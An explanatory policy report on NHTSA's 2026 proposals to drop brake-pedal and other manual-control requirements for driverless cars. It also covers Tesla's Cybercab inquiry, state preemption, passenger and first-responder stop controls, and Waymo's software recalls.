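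NHTSA (2026) would stop applying both windshield standards to cars without manual controls. The agency reasons that defrosters and wipers exist to give a driver a clear view. But a robotaxi still has to sense the road in rain and snow, and NHTSA warned that failing to keep the sensors clear could be a safety defect. It also expects manufacturers to give passengers a safe way to get out, for instance by warning them of hazards outside. The agency would rely on its recall powers instead of its current test, and it can use those powers only after a problem appears.

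NHTSA's October lighting proposal (Federal Register document 2026-21794) would allow optional cyan lamps, but this would not remove any obstacle for a car without manual controls. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 108 would still require a turn signal that cancels when the steering wheel rotates and a headlamp switch that the driver can work with a hand or foot. A final rule would have to change those requirements too before a robotaxi could meet the standard without a waiver.

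### Standards with no proposal yet

In July, NHTSA announced that it intended to update the standards for controls and displays, mirrors, stability control, sun visors, warning labels and lighting. It proposed the lighting changes three months later.

Rear visibility looks like the most difficult of these. No. 111 requires an inside mirror that shows the driver the road from no more than 61 metres behind the car to the horizon, an outside mirror on the driver's side, and a camera image of the area behind the car when reversing. Passengers don't need mirrors positioned for a driver. But the camera requirement protects people behind the car, especially small children, and a driverless car can still back over a child. If NHTSA deleted the requirement, no standard would cover that danger. If it instead required the car to detect children, it would have to write a test of the driving software's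 perception, which is much harder than moving a tyre placard.

Safety standard No. 101, which covers controls and displays, should be easier to deal with. Much of it applies only to controls that the manufacturer chooses to fit, so a car with few controls has less to comply with. That may be why Zoox did not need a waiver from it. For warnings that the driver must be able to see, NHTSA could require that passengers be able to see them, as its brake proposal does.

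Zoox's list includes crash-protection standards, but NHTSA says its planned changes to them cover sun visors and warning labels. Standard No. 201 requires a padded sun visor at each front outboard seat, and No. 208 requires an airbag warning on the visor. Both requirements make little sense in a vehicle where nobody needs to watch the road.

### Does a robotaxi need a steering wheel?

Press reports disagree on whether it would. Axios wrote in July that steering wheels were still required. CarScoops' *The Feds Might Let Robotaxis Skip The Steering Wheel* suggested that NHTSA might soon drop that requirement and quoted Morrison, who told CNBC that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a vehicle that no human will ever drive.

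Both accounts assume that a federal rule requires steering controls, but no such rule exists, as NHTSA acknowledged to Google in 2016. Two standards regulate steering controls directly, but only to protect the driver in a crash. No. 203 limits the force with which the steering control can hit the driver's chest, and No. 204 limits the distance a crash can push the steering column back to 127 millimetres. Neither has applied to vehicles without steering controls since the 2022 crash-protection rule.

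The main difficulty comes from standards on other equipment. The turn-signal clause in Standard No. 108 is the clearest example, because a signal cannot cancel "by steering wheel rotation" in a car without a steering wheel.

It is less clear whether Standard No. 126 rules out such a car. It requires electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, and the system must be able to monitor the driver's steering. In NHTSA's test, a machine turns the steering wheel in a set pattern while the car coasts at about 80 km/h. Yet Zoox got no waiver from No. 126 for a vehicle without a steering wheel. A manufacturer does not have to run NHTSA's test to certify a vehicle, so Zoox could have sent steering commands electronically. NHTSA has also already accepted in some contexts that software can be the driver.

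NHTSA therefore has no steering-wheel mandate to repeal. But it still needs to amend the turn-signal clause and find another way to steer the car in the stability test, and the brake proposal does neither.

### Eight years of groundwork

NHTSA first asked the public in February 2018 which standards were barriers to cars without manual controls. It also paid for a long research project on how 81 standards would apply to such vehicles and how a laboratory could test them. The results fill four volumes, covering 12, 18, 28 and 23 standards. The Virginia Tech brake trials were part of this project.

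NHTSA addressed crash protection first, in a 2022 rule that excluded vehicles that carry no people from some occupant-protection requirements. It left the crash-avoidance standards, including those for brakes, mirrors and lights, for later.

The work sped up under the AV Framework, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced in April 2025, partly to remove rules the department considers unnecessary barriers to automated vehicles. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* invited companies to point out anything the research had missed or that had changed since. The agency also noted that the Vehicle Safety Act calls for standards on performance, not design, and conceded that its standards sometimes block new technology by accident. The first proposals followed three months later.

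### Would the updates make exemptions unnecessary?

NHTSA says exemptions may become unnecessary once its updates are complete. Zoox's exemption is a way to test this, because its waivers show which standards an actual robotaxi could not meet.

NHTSA has proposed or announced changes to every standard on Zoox's list of eight except No. 205, on window glass. Unless NHTSA adds No. 205 to the programme, Zoox would have to change its windows or keep applying for exemptions. The gear-display and tyre-placard proposals would not shorten Zoox's list. NHTSA predicted that without the gear-display change, manufacturers would seek an exemption instead of fitting a display, but Zoox did not ask for that exemption.

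The announced updates also leave out No. 500, the low-speed vehicle standard from which Robomart wants relief, and No. 105, the brake standard for heavier vehicles.

So the statement is plausible for an ordinary-sized robotaxi with conventional glass, if NHTSA finishes everything it has announced. A manufacturer would have to wait for the last of the necessary rules. If NHTSA proposed a mirror rule in January 2027 and completed it in nine months, its fastest recent pace, the rule would be final in October 2027 and, after the usual 180-day delay, would take effect in spring 2028. Until then, even a car that met the new brake rule would need an exemption for its missing mirrors.

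### Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla began commercial Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without waiting for the proposed rule, after telling NHTSA that it had certified the cars as meeting all applicable standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, though only a small number were in service at first. The agency wants to know how far Tesla relied on a judgment that some standards did not apply to the car.

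Lars Moravy, a senior Tesla executive, has said the cap of 2,500 exempt vehicles a year would not apply to the Cybercab, according to Outlook Business' *US regulator NHTSA has opened an investigation*. If Tesla's certification stands, it can build as many as it likes, while Zoox remains under the cap. Zoox failed with the same approach, but Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) suggests Tesla may expect friendlier treatment now that the agency is rewriting the rules. Moravy told investors, "I feel like we have a partner there."

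On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, a legal demand for sworn answers to 21 requests. Failing to answer fully and truthfully can cost up to $139 million (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*). Tesla also had to hand over any evidence that the cars did not comply, including tests it considered invalid.

Tesla's reasoning is not public. NHTSA set a deadline of 30 September for Tesla's reply, then extended it to 30 October after Tesla asked for eight more weeks. The public version of the reply contains only one sentence, in which Tesla declares the entire file confidential, according to Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*.

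NHTSA's questions point to two possible defences. One is that standards written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one, which Lambert considers the core of Tesla's likely case. This might work for a provision about warnings "in front of" the driver, since the car has no driver. It is much weaker for the brake pedal, because Standard No. 135 applies to passenger cars generally, with no exception for driverless ones, and NHTSA told Google in 2016 that a car without a foot control would not comply. NHTSA would also have little reason to propose removing the requirement if it already did not apply.

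Tesla could reply that NHTSA is only clarifying what the standard has always meant. A court would start with the text, and under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) it may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the regulation is genuinely ambiguous. Deference could help Tesla with the vaguer provisions, but a requirement that brakes work "by means of a foot control" leaves little to interpret.

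The other possible defence involves temporary controls. According to CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the Cybercab with detachable controls, and whether Tesla relied on them to certify the car. Observers had seen Cybercab prototypes with a steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA had already turned down Tesla's request to provide for removable controls in the 2022 rule.

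Federal law prohibits a manufacturer from knowingly disabling equipment it installed to comply with a standard. If Tesla installed a brake pedal, certified the car and then removed the pedal, it would have to explain why this does not count as disabling required equipment. NHTSA has not established that Tesla did this.

Tesla has meanwhile continued to expand, and on 21 October Moravy said it aimed to deliver Cybercabs to a small group of customers by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). If NHTSA then found a violation, Tesla could park its own fleet but would normally have to offer customers a repair, a replacement or a refund. A repair might mean adding a brake pedal to a car designed without one.

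### What would a new brake rule fix for Tesla?

A final brake rule would remove the most obvious objection to Cybercabs built after it took effect. Tesla would still have to show that those cars met the new requirements, including a brake warning visible from every seat. It would also have to answer NHTSA's questions about the turn signals and the missing mirrors, which the brake rule would not cover.

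The rule would not apply to cars that Tesla has already built, but Tesla could apply for an exemption for them, since NHTSA's July interim rule allows exemptions to cover existing vehicles. The estimated 1,000 Cybercabs would fit under the annual cap of 2,500. Tesla would have to abandon its position that the cars comply, as Zoox did with its own. If the application took as long as Zoox's, Tesla would wait about 11 months for an answer.

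Tesla could instead concede the violation and ask NHTSA to find it inconsequential to safety, which would spare it a recall. A final brake rule would strengthen that request, because NHTSA would by then have concluded that such a car does not need a brake pedal. But NHTSA normally limits this relief to vehicles that had left the manufacturer's control by the time the manufacturer determined that they did not comply. Tesla plans to keep most Cybercabs in its own fleet, so the relief would mainly cover cars it had already sold.

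NHTSA could also decide that penalties are not worth pursuing once the pedal requirement is gone. Axios suggests that Tesla may be counting on this. In its September announcement, NHTSA gave no sign that it would do so and said that "existing standards remain in force" until it finishes the updates.

### Could a state still require a pedal?

Federal standards govern how manufacturers build a car, but states decide who may operate it and on what terms, through registration, traffic law, insurance and permits. A car that meets every federal standard can still need state permission to carry passengers. In California, a driverless taxi company needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Texas requires state authorization for commercial driverless vehicles and also requires their automated driving systems to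 comply with federal safety standards. An adverse federal finding on the Cybercab could therefore cause trouble for Tesla in Austin, although a missing pedal is arguably a fault in the car rather than in its driving system.

States have much less freedom to set equipment rules. Under 49 U.S.C. 30103(b)(1), when a federal standard is in effect, a state standard for "the same aspect of performance" must be identical to it. Today a state could require a foot brake in every car, because the federal standard also requires one.

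If NHTSA finalizes the brake rule, a state probably could not require a pedal in a car without manual controls. The federal standard would require on-board systems to activate the brakes of such a car, so a state pedal requirement would no longer be identical to it. A state might argue that the new standard covers automatic braking and leaves open whether passengers should also have a pedal, but this argument looks weak because NHTSA would have deliberately dropped the pedal while setting a different requirement for how the brakes work.

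A state's argument would be stronger for windshield wipers, because NHTSA proposes to take cars without manual controls out of the wiper standard entirely. The state could then say that no federal standard covers wipers on those cars. In *Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995), people injured in crashes with trucks sued the manufacturers for not fitting anti-lock brakes. A court had earlier suspended the federal stopping-distance requirement for those trucks, and the Supreme Court held that federal vehicle safety law did not block the lawsuits when no standard was in force. NHTSA would answer that it had considered wipers and found them unnecessary, whereas the trucks had no standard because a court had suspended it.

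Even where a federal standard applies, a state or city can demand higher performance from vehicles it buys for its own use. A city ordering driverless shuttles might try to use this exception to require a manual brake, but it would have to show that the brake counted as higher performance.

A state could also require a trained human operator in every robotaxi. That would regulate how companies use the vehicle, which is normally a state matter. But if the state required the operator to be able to brake by hand or foot, a manufacturer could argue that this was in effect a pedal requirement. The Trump administration wants less variation between states. NHTSA has said that its research on driving standards will support a single national standard to replace what it calls a "patchwork".

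Passengers and other road users would keep the right to sue. The Act provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from liability under common law, the law that courts develop through their decisions. Someone hurt in a robotaxi could argue that the design was defective because it gave passengers no way to brake.

The manufacturer might argue that such a verdict conflicts with the federal rule. That defence succeeded in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), where the Supreme Court found that NHTSA had deliberately given carmakers a choice between airbags and other restraints. It failed in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), because giving carmakers a choice of seat belt was not a significant aim of the regulation. The outcome would therefore depend largely on how NHTSA explained its decision to make pedals optional. NHTSA tentatively found no conflict with such lawsuits in its gear-display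 notice, but that finding may be of limited help here because few people would sue over a missing gear display.

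## How would passengers and emergency crews stop the car?

Under the proposal, passengers in a car without manual controls could stop it only if the manufacturer chose to provide a way, which NHTSA would not require. Police officers and firefighters would depend on the driving software, the company's remote staff or a tow truck. AAMVA (2026), which represents motor vehicle and law enforcement administrators in the United States and Canada, wants NHTSA to keep requiring manual brakes until it has dealt with both problems. The case for a manual brake is stronger for passengers than for emergency crews, because a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine has usually stopped already and the crew needs to move it.

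### Would passengers misuse a pedal?

NHTSA argues that leaving out the pedal is safer because a passenger could misuse it, by accident or on purpose. The car would then brake for no reason that drivers behind could see. If the pedal also switched the software off, the way pressing the brake cancels cruise control, nothing would be steering the car.

The risk is plausible, but NHTSA's abstract contains no figures on how often passengers do this, and neither do Sidley's and Crowell & Moring's accounts of the proposal. Even complete data from Waymo's fleet, where most cars have pedals, would be of little help because passengers are not supposed to sit in the driver's seat. Robotaxis with a pedal at a passenger's feet would provide a more useful comparison, but companies have little reason to build them.

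A passenger can misuse a stop button too. Accidental presses are less likely than with a pedal, since a designer can put the button under a cover or make the passenger hold it down, but these measures will not stop someone who misuses it on purpose. More importantly, a button can send a request that the software carries out while it keeps steering and monitoring the traffic behind, whereas a pedal applies the brakes as hard as the passenger presses. The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason to prefer a well-designed button to a pedal, but it does not justify letting a manufacturer leave out both.

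### What NHTSA leaves open

NHTSA took no position on passengers stopping the car, according to a footnote quoted in The Drive. The agency also left open how the software should respond to a passenger's request. Until it writes standards for automated driving, it plans to rely on its authority over vehicle defects.

NHTSA's recall authority is easier to use against a faulty stop button than a missing one. If a button failed and a passenger got hurt, NHTSA could investigate the fault and seek a recall. For a car built without a button, the agency would have to show that the omission created an unreasonable risk, even though no standard required one.

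According to AAMVA's account of the notice, a control that lets passengers request a stop would be separate from the main braking mechanism and would not count as part of the service brake or the parking brake. The stopping-distance tests would therefore not cover it, because they would start when the braking command goes out, which happens after the passenger's request. A car could take ten seconds to act on the request and still pass the tests. At 50 km/h it would travel 139 metres in that time, while the standard's formula allows 20 metres for the braking itself.

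The proposal would ban purely external braking signals, but a car could still comply even if its passengers had to use a phone app to request a stop. That request might go from the phone to the company's servers and back to the car, and it would fail wherever the phone had no signal.

### What robotaxis offer passengers

Waymo passengers can ask the car to pull over from inside the cabin or through the app. Smiley writes in *Going in circles*, a blog post about a Waymo that kept circling with a passenger inside, that neither the buttons in the car nor the one in the app worked. Her account is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong, but her engineering advice is sound either way. A stop button in the cabin should be wired in or use a local wireless link, because relying on the internet or failing when the car loses power would be a serious design flaw.

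The passenger could probably have ended that ride with a brake pedal within reach, and using it at low speed would have carried little risk. In a converted car, though, someone in the back seat can't reach the pedal without climbing into the front while the car is moving.

In 2020, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group linked to SAE International, published a best practice for letting passengers stop cars in robotaxi fleets. It covers two features, which WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* defines. An emergency stop commands the car to come to a controlled halt, after which the company's staff may restart it. An emergency call connects the passenger to the staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. The table compares both features with a brake pedal and an ordinary pull-over request.

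| What the passenger uses | What the car does | Who chooses where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pedal | Brakes as hard as the passenger presses | The passenger |
| Emergency stop | Comes to a controlled stop | The software |
| Pull-over request | Drives on until it finds a suitable place | The software |
| Emergency call | Drives on until staff intervene | The company's staff |

ANSI (2020), the body that coordinates US technical standards, reported that the consortium "strongly advocates" fitting an emergency stop, an emergency call or both. A car with only a call button would follow this recommendation, but its passenger would have to wait for somebody to answer. The consortium also wanted these features to be noticeably different from everyday functions, such as changing the route, so that a frightened passenger would not press the wrong control.

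Edward Straub, the consortium's director, compared the arrangement to an elevator, whose passengers do not control the car but know that they can stop it and ask for help. The comparison works better for the call button than for the stop, because a vehicle that stops in traffic can be hit from behind. AVSC acknowledged that the industry had no consensus on how much control to give passengers when a stop might have unexpected results in moving traffic, and NHTSA's footnote leaves that question open six years later.

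Passengers also differ in which controls they can use. A blind passenger may be unable to find a button on a touchscreen, a deaf passenger may be unable to use a voice call, and someone in a wheelchair may be unable to reach a pedal. In a February submission to NHTSA about the agency's safety research, not the brake proposal, the American Foundation for the Blind (2026) said that many people cannot use or operate vehicles that meet the federal standards. It asked NHTSA to make accessibility part of its research from now on. For passenger stop controls, that would mean testing them with disabled passengers before basing a rule on one design.

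Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that campaigns for stronger vehicle standards, does not want NHTSA to let manufacturers remove controls until passengers have a way to stop the ride. Shaun Kildare, its research director, told Axios that there has to be a mechanism to say "I want off of this ride". A required stop button would meet that demand. AAMVA goes further and asks for a manual brake.

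### Is it safer to stop at once?

The best argument against giving passengers a brake is that stopping immediately can be more dangerous than driving on. A passenger with a brake pedal but no steering wheel could not pull over, so the car might stop in a tunnel, on a railroad crossing or in the fast lane of a freeway.

A following driver at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6.4 m/s², the rate implied by the federal limit for cold brakes, needs about 102 metres to stop. The car covers 42 metres while the driver reacts and 60 while braking. A driver who rounds a bend and sees a stationary robotaxi closer than that will hit it or have to swerve. At 50 km/h the stopping distance is only 36 metres. A robotaxi stopped in the road is therefore much more dangerous on a freeway than on the city streets where robotaxis mostly operate, and a rule could treat the two differently.

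*Passenger initiated Emergency Stop* (2019), a technical paper on the subject, treats stopping in the lane as a fallback and describes how to do it:

- The car comes to a controlled stop in its own path, and may switch on its hazard lamps.
- It stays there until someone with authority, such as the fleet operator, allows it to move.
- If it may be there for long, it needs a way of standing still that does not depend on power.
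- It can warn passengers, in text or speech, that other vehicles may be passing close by.

The warning matters because a passenger who has just stopped a car in fright is likely to get out. NHTSA's proposal already covers keeping the car still without power, because it would require the parking brake to hold mechanically. It would leave the other steps to the manufacturer.

If every request to stop goes through the software, a fault that makes stopping urgent could also keep the car from acting on the request. A pedal connected to the brakes by hydraulic fluid would still work. So would a button wired to the brake controller, if the car could keep steering while it slowed. The button would give passengers most of what a pedal offers, with less risk of someone pressing it accidentally with a foot.

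Manufacturers have another reason to choose a button over a pedal. Under NHTSA's 2022 definition, a working pedal might count as a manual driving control, but a button that someone presses once probably would not.

NHTSA could require a stop button without first deciding how the software should drive. An engineer can check whether each passenger can reach the button, whether it works without an internet connection, and how many seconds pass before the car begins to slow. A rule on when the software may delay a stop, for example to clear a railroad crossing, is harder to write and could reasonably wait for the driving standards.

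### The administrators' objection

AAMVA's comment of 26 August is mainly about emergencies. Its members deal with automated vehicles at the roadside every day, and it says that human-operated controls have always let police, firefighters and paramedics handle vehicles safely. It is especially worried about cars that have stopped working. It also expects confusion if each company combines on-board braking with its own way for passengers to stop the car, and wants NHTSA to explain how the two will work together before changing the standard.

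The point about confusion is a good one, because a firefighter who deals with several makes of robotaxi needs to find the controls quickly. But AAMVA cites no incident in which a manual brake helped a crew, and its remedy does not suit a broken-down car very well.

A brake pedal cannot move a car that has stopped. To drive it away, an officer would also need a steering wheel and some means of accelerating, and No. 135 requires neither. Pushing it is possible only if the wheels turn. On level ground, a 2,000-kilogram car with free wheels takes a push of roughly 235 newtons, which one or two people can manage. If the parking brake has locked the rear wheels, and they carry half the weight on dry asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.7, the force is:

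F = 0.7 × 1,000 × 9.81 ≈ 6,900 newtons

The mechanical holding required to keep an unpowered robotaxi from rolling away also prevents a crew from pushing it aside. Pushing it would take a force about equal to the weight of a 700-kilogram object, so the crew would need a winch or wheeled dollies.

AAMVA has a better case for the parking brake control, because a hand lever releases the wheels without electricity. But many conventional cars already have a button instead, which No. 135 allows and which doesn't work when the battery is flat, so keeping today's rule would not guarantee crews a release that works in a car without power.

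### The letter of 8 July

In a letter to developers dated 8 July, seven weeks before AAMVA filed its comment, NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders". Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that such scenes are not rare "edge cases", and that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail.

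The letter names no company and describes no single incident. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) says Morrison was unmistakably targeting Waymo, which was running driverless cars in 11 US cities and had been involved in several high-profile incidents with first responders. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* also says the details point to Waymo, which has the largest fleet.

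If they are right, most of the cars involved had brake pedals. The pedals did not prevent the pattern, and the reason is easy to see in each situation the letter lists.

An officer on the street cannot reach a brake pedal inside a robotaxi that drives into an emergency scene. In January 2023, San Francisco's transport agencies told state regulators that a driverless car run by GM's subsidiary Cruise had approached hoses at a fire that month, and that firefighters could not stop it until they broke a front window. The car was a converted Chevrolet with a full set of controls, but a signal that the software recognised, or a stop control on the outside of the car, would have been more useful to the firefighters.

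A brake pedal doesn't help when a robotaxi is blocking an ambulance, for the reason given above. A complete set of controls might help, if an officer could get in, switch off the software and drive the car away. Crews will lose that option as companies replace converted cars with purpose-built ones, whether or not the brake standard still requires a pedal.

If the software fails to recognise smoke or flares, passengers may see the danger in time to stop the car with a brake pedal or a fast-acting stop button. Neither control would help in an empty robotaxi, so the lasting remedy is better software, such as the update Zoox supplied in its July recall over heavy smoke.

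Morrison asked for much the same. In his letter, he calls on developers to put their resources into fixing the problem and does not mention manual controls. He calls the failure a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as designed but whose design is not good enough. He does not use the word "defect", but he says NHTSA will use its enforcement authority against developers that leave significant safety concerns unaddressed.

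NHTSA said it would schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions. The letter sets no date for a fix and does not ask for written answers, so it does not oblige the companies to say publicly what they would change, although The Next Web describes the end of July as a deadline for presenting solutions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites the letter as a sign that scrutiny is growing along with the pace of innovation.

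The transport unions, some of whose members are first responders, used the letter in their comment on the brake proposal. Transportation Trades Department's *TTD Urges NHTSA to Withdraw Proposed Rule That Would Remove Brake Requirements* (2026) adds collisions with emergency vehicles and vehicles entering construction zones, which the letter does not mention. It also extends the concern to flaggers and line crews, who work in the road and rely on vehicles to behave predictably. These incidents support the unions' demand that NHTSA regulate the driving itself more than they support keeping the pedal.

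### What crews can use instead

Robotaxi companies write guides for emergency crews. NHTSA's listing of the public file on Zoox's exemption includes a document from January 2026 labelled "LEIP", the usual abbreviation for a law enforcement interaction plan. California requires such a plan before it lets a company test cars without a driver. The plan must explain how to reach the company's remote staff, how to tell whether the car is driving itself and how to remove it from the road. A guide is useful to crews that have trained with it, but they won't want to look one up during an emergency.

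A crew can also call the remote staff, who can tell the car to stay put or guide it out of the way. A 2024 California law, Assembly Bill 1777, requires driverless cars to have a two-way voice link for this purpose from July 2026. It also lets emergency officials send a company a message marking an area to avoid, and gives the company two minutes to direct its cars away. During a fire that lasts hours, such a message helps more than any control inside a car because it keeps other robotaxis from arriving.

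How well remote help works depends on the people providing it. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, investigated the companies' remote assistance. In March he told NHTSA that their policies and staff qualifications varied widely, and asked the agency to investigate too. Zoox's exemption requires trained assistants, but that condition would not apply to a company that needed no exemption.

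Remote help can also fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and held up traffic. The company later said that a surge of requests to its remote staff had caused delays. A brake pedal would not have helped either, because the cars had already stopped.

NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017, and the subjects it lists include emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. Companies could ignore the guidance because it is voluntary. NHTSA went further for electric cars in December 2024, when it adopted a rule requiring manufacturers to supply emergency-response information in a standard format. It could do the same for robotaxis. It could also require a parking-brake release that crews would find in the same place on every model and that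 would work without power or a phone connection.

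## Who checks that the car brakes when it should?

Before a driverless car goes into service, no federal official checks that it brakes when it should. The amended brake standard would test whether a car without a pedal stops within the permitted distance after its software sends the braking command, but no federal standard in force tests whether the software sends that command at the right moment. The manufacturer judges that, and NHTSA steps in afterwards through crash reports, investigations and recalls. The agency began work on a driving standard in March 2026 but has not proposed one, and transport unions want it in place before NHTSA drops the pedal requirement.

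### Good brakes and a bad decision

When it announced the proposal, NHTSA said that the update "ensures AVs can physically stop when commanded" and that the agency is developing requirements for real-world driving separately.

A car can pass the brake test and still hit an obstacle because its software brakes too late. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 100 km/h, its brakes just meet the 70-metre stopping limit, and an obstacle comes into its sensors' view 90 metres ahead. If the software sends the brake command at once, the car stops with 20 metres to spare. If it sends the command one second later, the car travels 28 metres in that second and hits the obstacle at about 36 km/h. The brake test would give the same result in both cases because it starts measuring when the command is sent.

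On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A car that meets FMVSS No. 135 can stop from 40 mph in about 31 metres on dry pavement, so braking power is unlikely to have been the problem. The software slowed the car when it should have stopped it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

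The error that led to the school-bus recall of December 2025 came after the cars had started braking. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back.

FMVSS No. 127, the standard on automatic emergency braking, is the closest thing to a federal test of the decision to brake. It will require cars to brake by themselves for a vehicle or pedestrian ahead, in a few scripted situations at set speeds. Manufacturers do not have to comply yet, and Sidley notes that NHTSA plans to change both the test requirements and the compliance date. The standard shows that the agency can write an objective test for a narrow braking decision, but the scripted situations do not include floodwater, school buses or closed lanes.

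### How NHTSA finds out about bad driving

Before its 2021 crash-reporting order, NHTSA learned about automated-vehicle crashes haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. It now follows up with companies that report crashes, looks for trends and can open a formal investigation.

NHTSA narrowed the order in June 2025. It dropped some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up, and it no longer requires monthly reports from companies with no crashes to report. The agency says most of the crashes the order covered before are still reportable.

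If a robotaxi drives through a closed lane but hits nobody, the order does not require the company to report it, even though the error is serious. Unless an exemption requires such reports, as Zoox's does, NHTSA depends more on complaints, press coverage and the company's voluntary disclosures.

A company that finds a safety defect must still tell NHTSA and remedy it. This duty and the agency's power to investigate are the main federal safeguards until a driving standard exists.

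### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles shows how the safeguard works. The recall covered cars with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. They could enter freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed because the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The dates below come from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

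| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, six times in all |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee begins its review and restricts freeway driving until it has put operational fixes in place |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
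| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again, until Waymo has found and dealt with the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 29 June | Every car capable of driverless operation has the update |

The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, weigh them more heavily against other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information on planned closures and let its remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

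Waymo updated the whole group of cars in only 13 days. It owns them all, so it did not have to write to owners or wait for them to visit a dealer. But 58 days passed between the first listed event and the decision to recall, and the seven Bay Area entries happened after the first round of fixes. Waymo's chronology mentions no crash and no federal investigation. The company's own committee noticed the pattern, and a less careful company might have taken longer.

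The problem continued after the June update. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the Route 101 closure. It also restricted its freeway driving in other states.

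Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for vehicles entering closed freeway lanes and the other for vehicles failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* (The Machine Record).

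It isn't clear whether the November entries had the same cause as those in the spring. Either way, a recall doesn't certify that the new software works. The company decides that itself, and the software is then tested on the road during the next construction season. In November, a state agency used its control over operating permits to take the cars off the freeway before the company filed its new federal recalls.

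Waymo's fifth-generation cars are converted Jaguars with brake pedals, which made no difference to any of these events.

### Do driverless cars crash less often?

Recalls show that driving software makes mistakes, but neither recalls nor NHTSA's crash reports show whether it makes more of them than people do. The 517 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in the second half of 2025 are allegations, and they include crashes that another driver may have caused. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven.

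One of the largest comparisons of driverless and human crash rates comes from Waymo's own researchers, who published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo cars drove with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. The researchers estimated the human crash rate in the same areas from police records, adjusting for injuries missing from those records. Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The last figure is less certain because such crashes are rare.

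Differences this large are hard to explain by errors in the benchmark, even though the company produced the study. But the comparison covers ordinary streets, not the freeway construction zones where Waymo had trouble in 2026. It also covers too few miles to compare death rates reliably. American drivers average about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles of average human driving.

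The results also cover only Waymo's software, so they are not evidence about the Cybercab. The brake rule would apply to every manufacturer, including any whose cars have driven only a few thousand miles without a driver.

The cars in the study had brake pedals. The study shows that a fleet can achieve a low crash rate without anyone pressing them, which supports NHTSA's view that the pedal does little in normal service. It can't show how often a pedal within a passenger's reach would prevent or cause a crash.

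### What would a federal driving test look like?

NHTSA has been asking for years how to judge driving software. Its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) invited comments on how to define and assess the software's safety objectively. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, answered that mature automated vehicles were not yet on the market, so there was too little data to show which new standards were needed. That argument was fair in 2020 but is much weaker now that thousands of robotaxis carry paying passengers.

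The current effort began on 10 March 2026, when NHTSA announced a rulemaking that it expects to lead to one or more new safety standards. According to the rulemaking's entry in the federal rule agenda (RIN 2127-AM99), which Sidley quotes, NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies", meaning things a driving system must be able to do, and to assess them with "objective, practicable, and repeatable" tests. It also wants measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. The rulemaking is at the pre-rule stage, so the next formal step is a request for comments rather than a proposed text.

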